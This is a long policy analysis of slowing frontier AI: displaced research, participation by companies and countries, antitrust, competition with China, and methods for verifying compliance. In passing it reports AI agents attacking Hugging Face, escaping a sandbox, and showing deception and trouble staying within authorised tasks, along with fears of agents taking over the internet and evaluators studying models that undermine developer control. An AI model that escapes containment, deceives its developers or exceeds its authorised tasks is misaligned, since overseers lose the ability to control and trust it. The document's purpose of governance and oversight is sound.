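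### How much of the effort would be new

Companies already do all of these things. OpenAI started building reasoning models and running thousands of agents when no pause was in place. Only the extra progress that a pause causes along these routes counts against it, and that may be modest.

A ban on final training runs that left everything else legal would let labs move the compute for those runs into other research. OpenAI spent a tenth of its 2024 research compute budget on final runs. Moving that tenth would have given its other research 11% more compute. Under Tadepalli's formula, which has an exponent of 0.45 for compute, research would then have gone about 5% faster. At MiniMax, where final runs took 23% of the spending, the same calculation gives a 12% speedup.

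The growth in compute that such a ban would leave alone matters far more. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising about fourfold a year. If its research compute rose at the same rate, the formula implies that research would speed up by 87% in a year, with or without a ban on final runs. But investors might pay for fewer chips if companies could no longer use them to train larger models, and then some of the blocked effort would disappear.

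Efficiency research also needs compute of its own. Ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, so researchers have to try them at scale. How much this matters depends on whether additional researchers, human or AI, can replace missing chips. Suppose a rule cuts a company's research compute by three quarters while AI doubles its effective labour:

| Relationship between labour and compute | Speed of research afterwards |
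|---|---|
| Either can fully replace the other | 21% faster |
| Tadepalli's formula, in between | 22% slower |
| Neither is any use without the other | 75% slower |

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate whether compute and labour can replace each other in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that the two could in their basic model, but not when they accounted for experiments needing more compute as frontier models grow. The data cover only four companies and the two results conflict, so the question is still open.

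The difference between the two models is useful for designing a rule, though. If efficiency research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to full scale, a cap on the size of training runs would keep those experiments affordable, and a growing company could run more of them every year. A cap on total research compute would reduce their number, so it should slow efficiency research more than a cap on each run. It would also cover reinforcement learning and agents that do research.

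Some displaced effort would be harmless or even helpful. In the Chinese case, most of the papers Jin and colleagues counted were about making models smaller and cheaper to run. Chan told another House committee that China's industry focuses more on efficiency, adoption and robots than America's does, which Chan attributes partly to the shortage of compute and capital and partly to government policy. Developers short of compute seem to have put much of their effort into spreading AI instead of advancing it.

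Under a pause, American companies might shift their research to cheaper inference and products such as software for coordinating agents, since they have customers to serve. But cheaper inference makes it easier to run a model for longer or in larger groups, and better coordination software increases what agents can do. Safety research would be a better use of the effort, which is why the AI Futures Project would require companies to spend a fixed share of compute on it. Without such a requirement, most companies would probably work on products instead.

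Displaced research effort looks like a serious problem for a limit on pretraining alone, because companies have already made large gains from post-training. It is a smaller problem for a limit on all research compute, including inference, because companies could then evade the limit mainly by using the permitted compute better.

### How to tell whether a pause had displaced research

If algorithmic progress sped up after a pause began, the pause might not be the cause, though critics would blame it. The loss of OpenAI's models began to fall about seven times as fast in early 2026, when no pause was in force. If a pause on large training runs had happened to start that January, the speedup would have looked like strong evidence that the pause had pushed research effort into algorithms.

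A fair test needs a comparison group. Jin and colleagues compared Chinese with American developers, and language-model projects with other software, before and after each policy event. Analysts could do the same for a pause by comparing developers close enough to the limit for it to restrict them with developers far below it:

extra gain = (restricted group's rate after ÷ before) ÷ (unrestricted group's rate after ÷ before)

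Suppose efficiency among restricted developers improved threefold a year before the pause and sixfold a year afterwards, while the rate among smaller, unrestricted developers rose from threefold to fourfold. The restricted group's yearly improvement would then be 50% greater than the general trend would explain, since (6/3) ÷ (4/3) = 1.5, and displacement would be a plausible cause. This estimate would be too low if the smaller developers copied the new methods, because their rate would rise too.

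Today's estimates of efficiency gains range from twofold to fiftyfold a year, which is too wide to detect an effect of that size. Records of what companies put into research would be much more precise. The most useful would be monthly figures for how each company divides its compute among pretraining, post-training, experiments, inference for its own research and serving customers. Staff transfers and job advertisements would show where people had gone. To track the use of longer reasoning and groups of agents, evaluators could record how many tokens and model copies each company used to get its best results.

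Published papers alone would be a poor guide to whether research had shifted toward efficiency. Analysts should at least use the share of papers on efficiency rather than the number, so that they don't mistake growth in the whole field for a shift. But a company whose main remaining advantage was its algorithms would have a strong reason to stop publishing them, so the number of papers on efficiency could fall while the research increased.

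A government needs to start collecting all of these records well before the pause so that it has a baseline to compare later records with.

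## Who would have to take part

Research that a limit blocks at one developer can continue at another that the limit does not cover. Suppose a group of developers stops for d months, and the best developer outside the group is g months behind. If the outsider keeps working at its old speed, the world reaches the next level of capability late by:

delay = the smaller of d and g

A group that stopped for a year while an outsider was seven months behind would delay the frontier by only seven months, after which the outsider would lead. Bringing in more participants helps mainly by widening the gap between the group and the nearest outsider.

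The gaps between frontier AI developers are currently short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag at seven months.

| Who stops | Best developer outside the group | Longest delay to the frontier |
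|---|---|---|
| One leading company | Another American company | A few months at most |
| All leading American companies | A Chinese company | About 7 months |
| The United States and China | A developer elsewhere, such as the K2 Team in the United Arab Emirates | Longer, but nobody has measured the gap |

Developers that didn't take part could slow down without a leader to copy, or speed up if they attracted the leader's staff and customers.

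### One company

OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped or delayed work without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI's agents had again escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, and that the company was pausing training a second time.

OpenAI also shelved a model that month. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in tests of alignment, or how well a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it gave up one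 product but was not out of the market for long.

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It also moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety projects. Amodei may extend the delay if progress on safety and security disappoints, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), but models already on sale remain available.

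OpenAI's two training halts followed accidents, while Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. The staff transfer may matter more than the delay, because the transferred staff can't spend the extra weeks improving existing models.

It's unclear how much the six-week delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, so investors apparently didn't expect it to lose much. The effect on the frontier is also limited. If Anthropic's nearest rival is one month behind, a six-week delay postpones the next level of capability by one month and gives the rival the lead. If a rival is already ahead, the delay doesn't postpone that level at all.

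Anthropic has long used this kind of reasoning to explain why it builds frontier models. In September, Amodei wrote that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic's alternative was a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the frontier gets others to copy its safety practices. For example, Amodei asks recruits who join because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, Amodei says, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. Amodei concedes that a leading company has the most influence on its rivals but also speeds up the whole field.

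Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

A company that halts alone can gain a few weeks or months, and it prevents accidents with its own models, so the claim that stopping alone helps no one seems too strong. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI, so a halt at OpenAI would have prevented that attack even if every other company had carried on. But one company can't gain the year or two that Amodei hopes for by halting alone.

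### Amodei's three-step plan

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed a plan for slowing down together. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. The plan has three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company lets them check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November.
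2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that those governments comply. Amodei's November essay names China and adds that the United States should keep its export controls.

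Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX's AI division, all responded in favour the same day, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

Agreeing that everyone should slow down was easier than the steps that remain. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Leicht points out that the industry would still have to decide what "paced" research means and how to check compliance, and the government would have to bind anyone who refused. Leicht adds that some frontier developers do not support the plan, and that even one major holdout would leave the risk almost as high. The formula implies roughly the same if the holdout is only a month or two behind.

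### Competition law

American competition law lets a company slow down by itself, but rivals who agree to do so together risk being treated as a cartel.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in federal court in California. They argue that the executives' public exchange amounted to an illegal agreement, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all paying U.S. subscribers. They do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

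Plaintiffs in a competition case would have to show that the companies made an agreement, and four executives publicly supporting the same idea have not necessarily made one. But a company that loses a private competition case in the United States can owe three times the damages, so even a weak case may discourage lawyers from approving joint talks.

Good intentions may not be much of a defence under antitrust law. Courts usually judge cooperation between rivals under the "rule of reason", which compares the harm to competition with the benefits to competition, and safety is a different kind of benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it could forbid its members to compete on price because low bids would lead to unsafe structures. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which includes competition experts' views on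 an AI slowdown, cited that case as a reason agencies arguably can't trade competition for safety.

Most of the contributors opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One suggested that companies ask for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. Another warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that limit competition. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

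Whether the companies could defend an agreement probably depends on what they agree to do. Sharing test methods and incident reports through a standards body looks fairly easy to defend. A promise that nobody will train past a given loss until some milestone is reached, as Pachocki proposed, looks much more like the agreement that the subscribers allege.

Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" before starting. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators had already tried to help by securing a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

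A law that limited how fast each company could advance its research would remove most of the coordination problem, since the companies would be obeying the government and would not need to agree among themselves. They can begin pacing their research without the government, but they would probably need it for a firm limit.

### Who should set the terms

Critics of the plan suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an exemption from competition law (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called the companies' request for a broad exemption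 "moat-digging".

Similar criticism came from outside the government. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) says that slowing the "frontier" sounds like statesmanship but works like a moat. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, but also proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership.

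A slowdown could protect the leading companies in two ways. Rules with high fixed costs would burden small companies most, but this concern is weak because Amodei's proposed legislation would cover only companies at or near the frontier. The stronger concern is that the leaders would keep their lead for longer. If every frontier company slowed to half speed, a rival three months behind would need six months to reach the leader's current level, and the leader would have twice as long to win customers. Anthropic is one of the leaders, so it would benefit. However, it delayed its own pretraining before any rule required its rivals to do the same, which a company interested only in protecting its lead would have had little reason to do.

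In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's worry is sincere but thinks that commercial ambition comes first, since Anthropic was then preparing to go public. Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn the same and the money comes from Anthropic's backers, they are hardly independent. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose large fines.

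That is a good argument for legislation, which Amodei also wants, but who should write it is still in dispute. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would give the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and national governments. An assembly could legitimately decide how much risk people should accept in return for faster progress, but it would still need experts to turn that decision into a limit and governments to enforce it.

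### The White House

The US government can stop a company quickly when it wants to. Its action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 kept both offline worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). The government has shown much less interest in a general slowdown. In mid-September, Leicht judged that President Donald Trump did not want to turn the companies' plan into policy and that Congress was unlikely to act in time.

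Two weeks later, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the White House meeting. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Amodei says that the Accord also recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators.

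Audits and board oversight could help enforce a limit, but they don't set one. A company could pass every audit and still develop new models as fast as it liked. The Accord is therefore closer to the first step of Amodei's plan than to the second.

Trump's later remarks left little room for a mandatory slowdown. In early November, he accepted "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

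### Would a slowdown give China the lead?

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. It rests on four premises:

1. The United States is ahead, but by little enough that a slowdown could cost it the lead.
2. Chinese developers would keep going if American ones slowed down.
3. They have the chips and the methods to move ahead, and not only to catch up.
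4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers of continuing at full speed.

The evidence for a small American lead is good. Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is close to Epoch AI's range of 4 to 14 months. But Epoch AI's estimate covers only public models. American companies' unreleased models may be further ahead, and those matter most if AI is helping to build its successors.

China's first response suggests its developers would keep going. The Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering", according to Leicht and Singer. Singer attributes this partly to China's fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain its economy, and thinks Beijing may change its position as Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

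Some Chinese officials and scientists appear to have worries of their own. The Guardian's headline about the ministry's remark also mentioned a warning from China's spy chief about a threat to Communist Party rule. At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese scientists including Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Western colleagues in a statement that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This behavior is close to what Amodei now wants to prevent, but scientists do not set China's policy.

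The two governments have taken one small step together, a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House announced it after a Chinese state visit to Washington in September, and Amodei welcomed it. The hotline sets no limits and is less than the joint declaration that Scher and colleagues propose as the first step toward a treaty, but officials could use it to discuss a limit.

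Supporters of a slowdown also reply that Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so a slower American frontier would slow them as well. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let L be the American lead in months, r the share by which American progress slows, and s the share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress. Then:

months until China catches up = L / (r × (1 − s))

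With a lead of seven months, the results are:

| American slowdown | Chinese progress is independent (s = 0) | Half of it depends on American progress (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 7 months | 14 months |
| Half speed | 14 months | 28 months |
| 10% slower | 70 months | 140 months |

Nobody has measured s. Z.ai's delay in November suggests that it is well above zero, although the company soon found a substitute. The value of s may also change over time. While Chinese models are behind, their developers can keep distilling existing American models, even if American companies have stopped building better ones. Once they catch up, they have no stronger model to learn from. The dependence on American models is therefore stronger evidence that China would struggle to pull ahead than that it would fail to catch up.

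Chips are the other obstacle to moving ahead. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. These limits would matter most during a short slowdown. Over several years, Huawei could expand production, and if American developers stopped completely, even a developer with few chips could overtake them.

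In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but questions whether a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei believes. A slightly better model does not obviously give a country military dominance, which also depends on manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh those factors. China might also react dangerously if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

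The argument is convincing against a long halt by the United States alone, but much weaker against a modest slowdown. If the United States had a seven-month lead and wanted to keep three months in reserve, it could run at half speed for eight months, even if Chinese progress did not slow. A 14-day wait before using each new model in research would use up the lead much more slowly.

Amodei wants to combine slower progress with export controls, so that the US lead lasts longer. But export controls also add to China's suspicion that talk of safety is a way to contain it. A deal might require the United States to relax the controls, which would leave it with a smaller lead if the deal collapsed. Whether either government would take such a risk depends largely on how soon it could detect cheating by the other.

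Some American developers, the Trump administration and Beijing are all holding out, so people who think participation is impossible can point to resistance at every level. All three took their positions within the past year, and Trump signed the Accord only two weeks after his administration first criticized the companies. But none has yet accepted a limit on speed.

### Open-weight developers and other countries

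Even if the United States and China agreed, models that people have already downloaded would remain in use. Anyone with enough chips could keep training them and skip the expensive pretraining. An agreement could therefore restrain only capabilities beyond what people can build from the best open-weight models.

The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the frontier. If only American companies slowed down, these models would become more attractive to customers each month, and the capability freely available to everyone would keep rising. This is a strong reason to bring in China early. An agreement could let Chinese companies publish smaller models while prohibiting the release of weights near the limit.

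The few organisations that pretrain large models would be easier to reach than the many that modify them. But not all of those few are American or Chinese. The K2 Team, for example, is based in the United Arab Emirates, which would gain influence if the United States and China stopped and it did not.

The countries that supply chips could limit AI development in countries outside an agreement, even without their consent. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, the Netherlands makes the machines needed to print them, and South Korea makes much of their memory. If these suppliers joined the agreement and refused to sell to non-members, a new developer would find it very hard to build a large data centre. The refusal would not affect chips that non-members already own, so it would work better if it began early.

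Countries without frontier developers or chip factories have less power to block an agreement, but they would still suffer from a biological or cyber attack. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that coordination among democracies is therefore not enough. It proposes a United Nations process on verification, with the most exposed countries playing a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. Under this proposal, a body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and could restrict them.

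Such a body might persuade countries that would never accept rules written in Washington. But the institute wants the process to start before the next major leap in capability, which may be only months away, and the United Nations rarely negotiates that fast. A smaller agreement could start sooner. If the leading American companies accepted a limit first, their current lead might give governments up to about seven months to bring in China and the chip suppliers. But companies outside the agreement might use those months to catch up, and would then have more to lose by joining.

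## Whether compliance could be checked

A government that slows its own developers will want proof that its rivals have slowed down too. What counts as proof depends on which limit is being checked.

| Limit on | What an inspector has to establish | What the inspector could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Where the chips are and what they have been running | Chips that nobody declared |
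| Prediction error or benchmark scores | How well the developer's best model does on the test | A better model that the developer did not submit |
| Dangerous abilities | The same, with the tools and number of copies an attacker might use | An ability nobody thought to test |
| Use of AI in AI research | Which models did which internal work, and how much compute it took | Capability research under another label |
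| Research itself | What people and AI models have been working on | Small experiments and unwritten ideas |

An inspector can answer most questions about chips by looking at the machines. Checking compliance with the limits lower in the table depends more on reading confidential records and judging the purpose of the work.

### Counting chips and checking their work

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would first locate chips by tracking them from the factory rather than searching for hidden data centres, because few companies make the chips and developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a worldwide registry that records each change of owner, and would also require sellers to check who their buyers are and where the chips end up.

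Inspectors could start confirming these records immediately. They would visit each declared site, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. They could also check a chip's rough location remotely by timing its responses to servers in different parts of the world. That would reduce the number of visits, but each chip would need a secret key to identify itself, and a thief who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

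Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. A data centre could keep a register of every job, and inspectors would verify enough of it to show that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. At half its peak speed, an H100 chip would need about 560,000 hours to perform 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's ceiling. A site with 10,000 of these chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to verify more than 92% of them, or more than 99% at a site with 100,000 chips. Unverified hours also add up from one month to the next.

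Inspectors can reduce the work by checking jobs at random. Suppose all jobs are the same size and inspectors can recognise a false entry by running the job again. If the smaller site hid a forbidden run behind 7.8% of its jobs, 50 random checks would find at least one false entry 98% of the time. The larger site would only have to falsify 0.78% of its jobs, so 50 checks would find a false entry 32% of the time, and inspectors would need about 380 checks to reach 95%. Inspectors also need a job's code and data to repeat it. Scher and Thiergart would do this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which they call "a tall order".

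Their estimates of readiness, from November 2024, vary widely:

| Method | What it would show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Declared chips exist and stay where they are | Immediate, if governments grant access |
| Location reports from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Needs new chips or an added processor, and better protection against tampering |
| Repeating a sample of jobs | The register is accurate | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
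| Power readings | What kind of work the chips are doing | Probably hard to make reliable against a state that wants to hide something |
| Narrow data links between groups of chips | The chips cannot join a large training run | Needs minor changes to existing technology, and access to the site |
| A tamper-resistant processor beside each chip | The chip's memory matches the declared job | One version might take less than two years to design and test, and would fit existing chips |

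Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate freely with one another but allow the group only a narrow connection to the outside. This would hinder training, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust its weights. It would interfere much less with inference, because chips that answer customers mainly send out text. The restriction would therefore suit a pause on training that lets companies keep serving customers, but it would not stop a company from using those chips to run AI agents that do research.

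Al Ramiah and colleagues would go further and build limits into the hardware, such as a cap on the number of operations or a licence without which the chip stops working. They concede that such measures are not ready.

IFP judged in August 2026 that no technical method for checking how a rival uses its chips was mature. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide worked on the problem, and most of the promising ideas had no working prototype. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about an early agreement because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. IFP agrees that governments could rely on large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns, but considers these measures intrusive or aggressive.

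How compliance is checked affects which limit governments can agree on. It is much easier for inspectors to confirm that a data centre is switched off than that it is doing only permitted research. IFP therefore warns that without better tools for checking, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. A purely domestic rule is easier to enforce, since a government can threaten its own companies with legal action.

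### Building the missing tools

IFP proposes a verification consortium led jointly by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and industry. The first obstacle is the cost of hardware. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a good cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. The consortium would ask companies to donate equipment for research teams to share.

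It would also run competitions. Some would offer a prize for solving one well-defined problem, such as working out from power readings what kind of job a chip is running. In a larger contest, each team would get a small cluster and make mock agreements with the others about its use. Teams could win money by breaking an agreement without being caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. This seems the most valuable of IFP's proposals, because a method that works when everyone cooperates may fail against a government with billions of dollars to spend on beating it.

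The consortium would then build a pilot data centre to test whether the parts work together at a reasonable cost. IFP also wants research programmes at the National Science Foundation and at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its precedent is Project Vela, which developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests.

One tool IFP hopes for is an AI system, trusted by both sides, that would read a company's confidential records, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory. This could greatly reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy, but both sides would need good reason to believe that nobody had tampered with the system.

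None of these tools would find a data centre that a country had not declared. IFP leaves that to intelligence agencies, which would use satellite images, heat sensors, informants and records of chip sales.

### Testing the right model

An outside laboratory could check a limit on prediction error or benchmark scores by running the test itself, but it would need to know that it had the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a sealed part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved and reveals neither side's secrets. The laboratory has tested the right model if the code and weights match those the company is using. Simple versions of this method may arrive soon, but current chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

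A good test result proves that a developer can build a model at least that strong. It is harder to show that the developer has no better model, which inspectors would need to do because a limit applies to its strongest one. They would have to rely on the chip records. If they had accounted for every large training run and tested the resulting models, a much better base model would have to come from undeclared chips.

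Checking compute records works better for prediction error than for benchmark scores. A much lower prediction error usually takes a large pretraining run, which shows up clearly in the records. Benchmark scores can rise through post-training, which took the K2 Team less than two weeks. An inspector who tested a model in March might find that the company had a considerably better version by April and had used little extra compute to make it.

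Tests before release also come too late for a rule that covers internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Whoever checks compliance has to know which unfinished models exist, which is difficult to learn from outside the company.

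### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei calls embedding evaluators in AI companies the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing. These evaluators work inside a company by invitation. Nuclear power offers a stricter precedent than the bank supervisors Amodei has in mind. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear plant since 1978, and a power company can't send them away.

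Among AI developers, Anthropic has given outside evaluators the most access. Its terms were much stricter before September. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff access comparable to an employee's and gave up its veto over their conclusions. It kept the right to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

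METR's study of research at Anthropic shows why inside access matters. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the true factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If a pacing rule had taken effect at a factor of two, a reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic was below the threshold, without knowing, as METR did, how close it was.

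Anthropic told METR that it redacted parts of the study to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This reason is legitimate and will come up under any limit on research, because the records that best show how fast a company is improving its models may also show competitors how to improve theirs.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four partners:

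- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control.
- **METR** will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work.
- **Goodfire** will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

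Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the access falls short of what Sam Altman promised in September. The terms support this criticism, since Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests to see more. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish the results, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. By 4 December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot so much that it might not reach a conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

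Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation also have a reason to avoid offending it. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study, apart from free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers an earlier pilot with several companies, acknowledges that the need for good relations affected how readily METR challenged redactions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions, and its openness is a good sign. A government inspector with a legal right of entry would have less need for such compromises.

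OpenAI's pilots mostly test how models behave and whether safeguards work, so they would not show whether the company had obeyed a limit on compute or capability. Evaluators would need a full list of the company's models and records of what each chip had been used for to check that.

Even with complete access, an evaluator inside one company can't see chips the company hasn't disclosed or what its rivals are training. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could compare them if both allowed it. A Chinese official would still have to trust an American nonprofit's word about American companies, and an American official would have no similar evaluator reporting on Chinese companies. Embedded evaluators are therefore a good way to check compliance with domestic rules, but they can only be a small part of an international agreement.

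### Evidence of forbidden research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could enforce a treaty that bans certain research, and leaves open which research the ban should cover. There are three main kinds of violator: a state with a secret project, a known company that mostly obeys the law, and individual researchers with few resources.

For a known company, the clearest evidence would be code that implements a new training method. Inspectors could also look for experiment logs, notes, and conversations in which someone asks an AI model to work on a forbidden problem. Secret projects would leave less direct signs, such as chip rentals and the hiring of specialists. It would also be suspicious if a model improved while compute and research were supposed to be frozen, but the improvement could only prompt an investigation, because nobody can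 precisely predict a model's capability from the resources used to build it.

Scher lists 28 measures in four groups, ordered within each group by an informal judgement of costs and benefits:

| Group | Number | Top measure | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers | Easy to start |
| Declared companies and researchers | 12 | AI systems that review code | Similar tools exist, but companies can't yet prove that the tools see all the code |
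| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods | Depends on chip monitoring that still needs research |
| Preventing spread | 3 | Not building models that can automate AI research | Nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability |

Whistleblowers rank high because they can reveal a project that has no visible data centre. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a US financial regulator, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For AI, governments might also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family. Interviews and ordinary intelligence work could begin quickly too.

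Governments may be reluctant to use a right to inspect each other's AI facilities, even if a treaty grants it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, and the host cannot refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. Governments may also hesitate to accuse each other of secret AI research, especially if their evidence comes from spies.

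Ideas are harder to police than large training runs because testing them takes little equipment. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, or about 10^21 operations in total, which eight H100s at half speed could perform in three days. The draft treaty would not require a developer to declare a cluster of that size or the experiment run on it, and Scher knows of no way to reliably find every such cluster in the world. A new method may also be only a few lines of code, which a researcher can remember, and nobody can take it back once it has spread.

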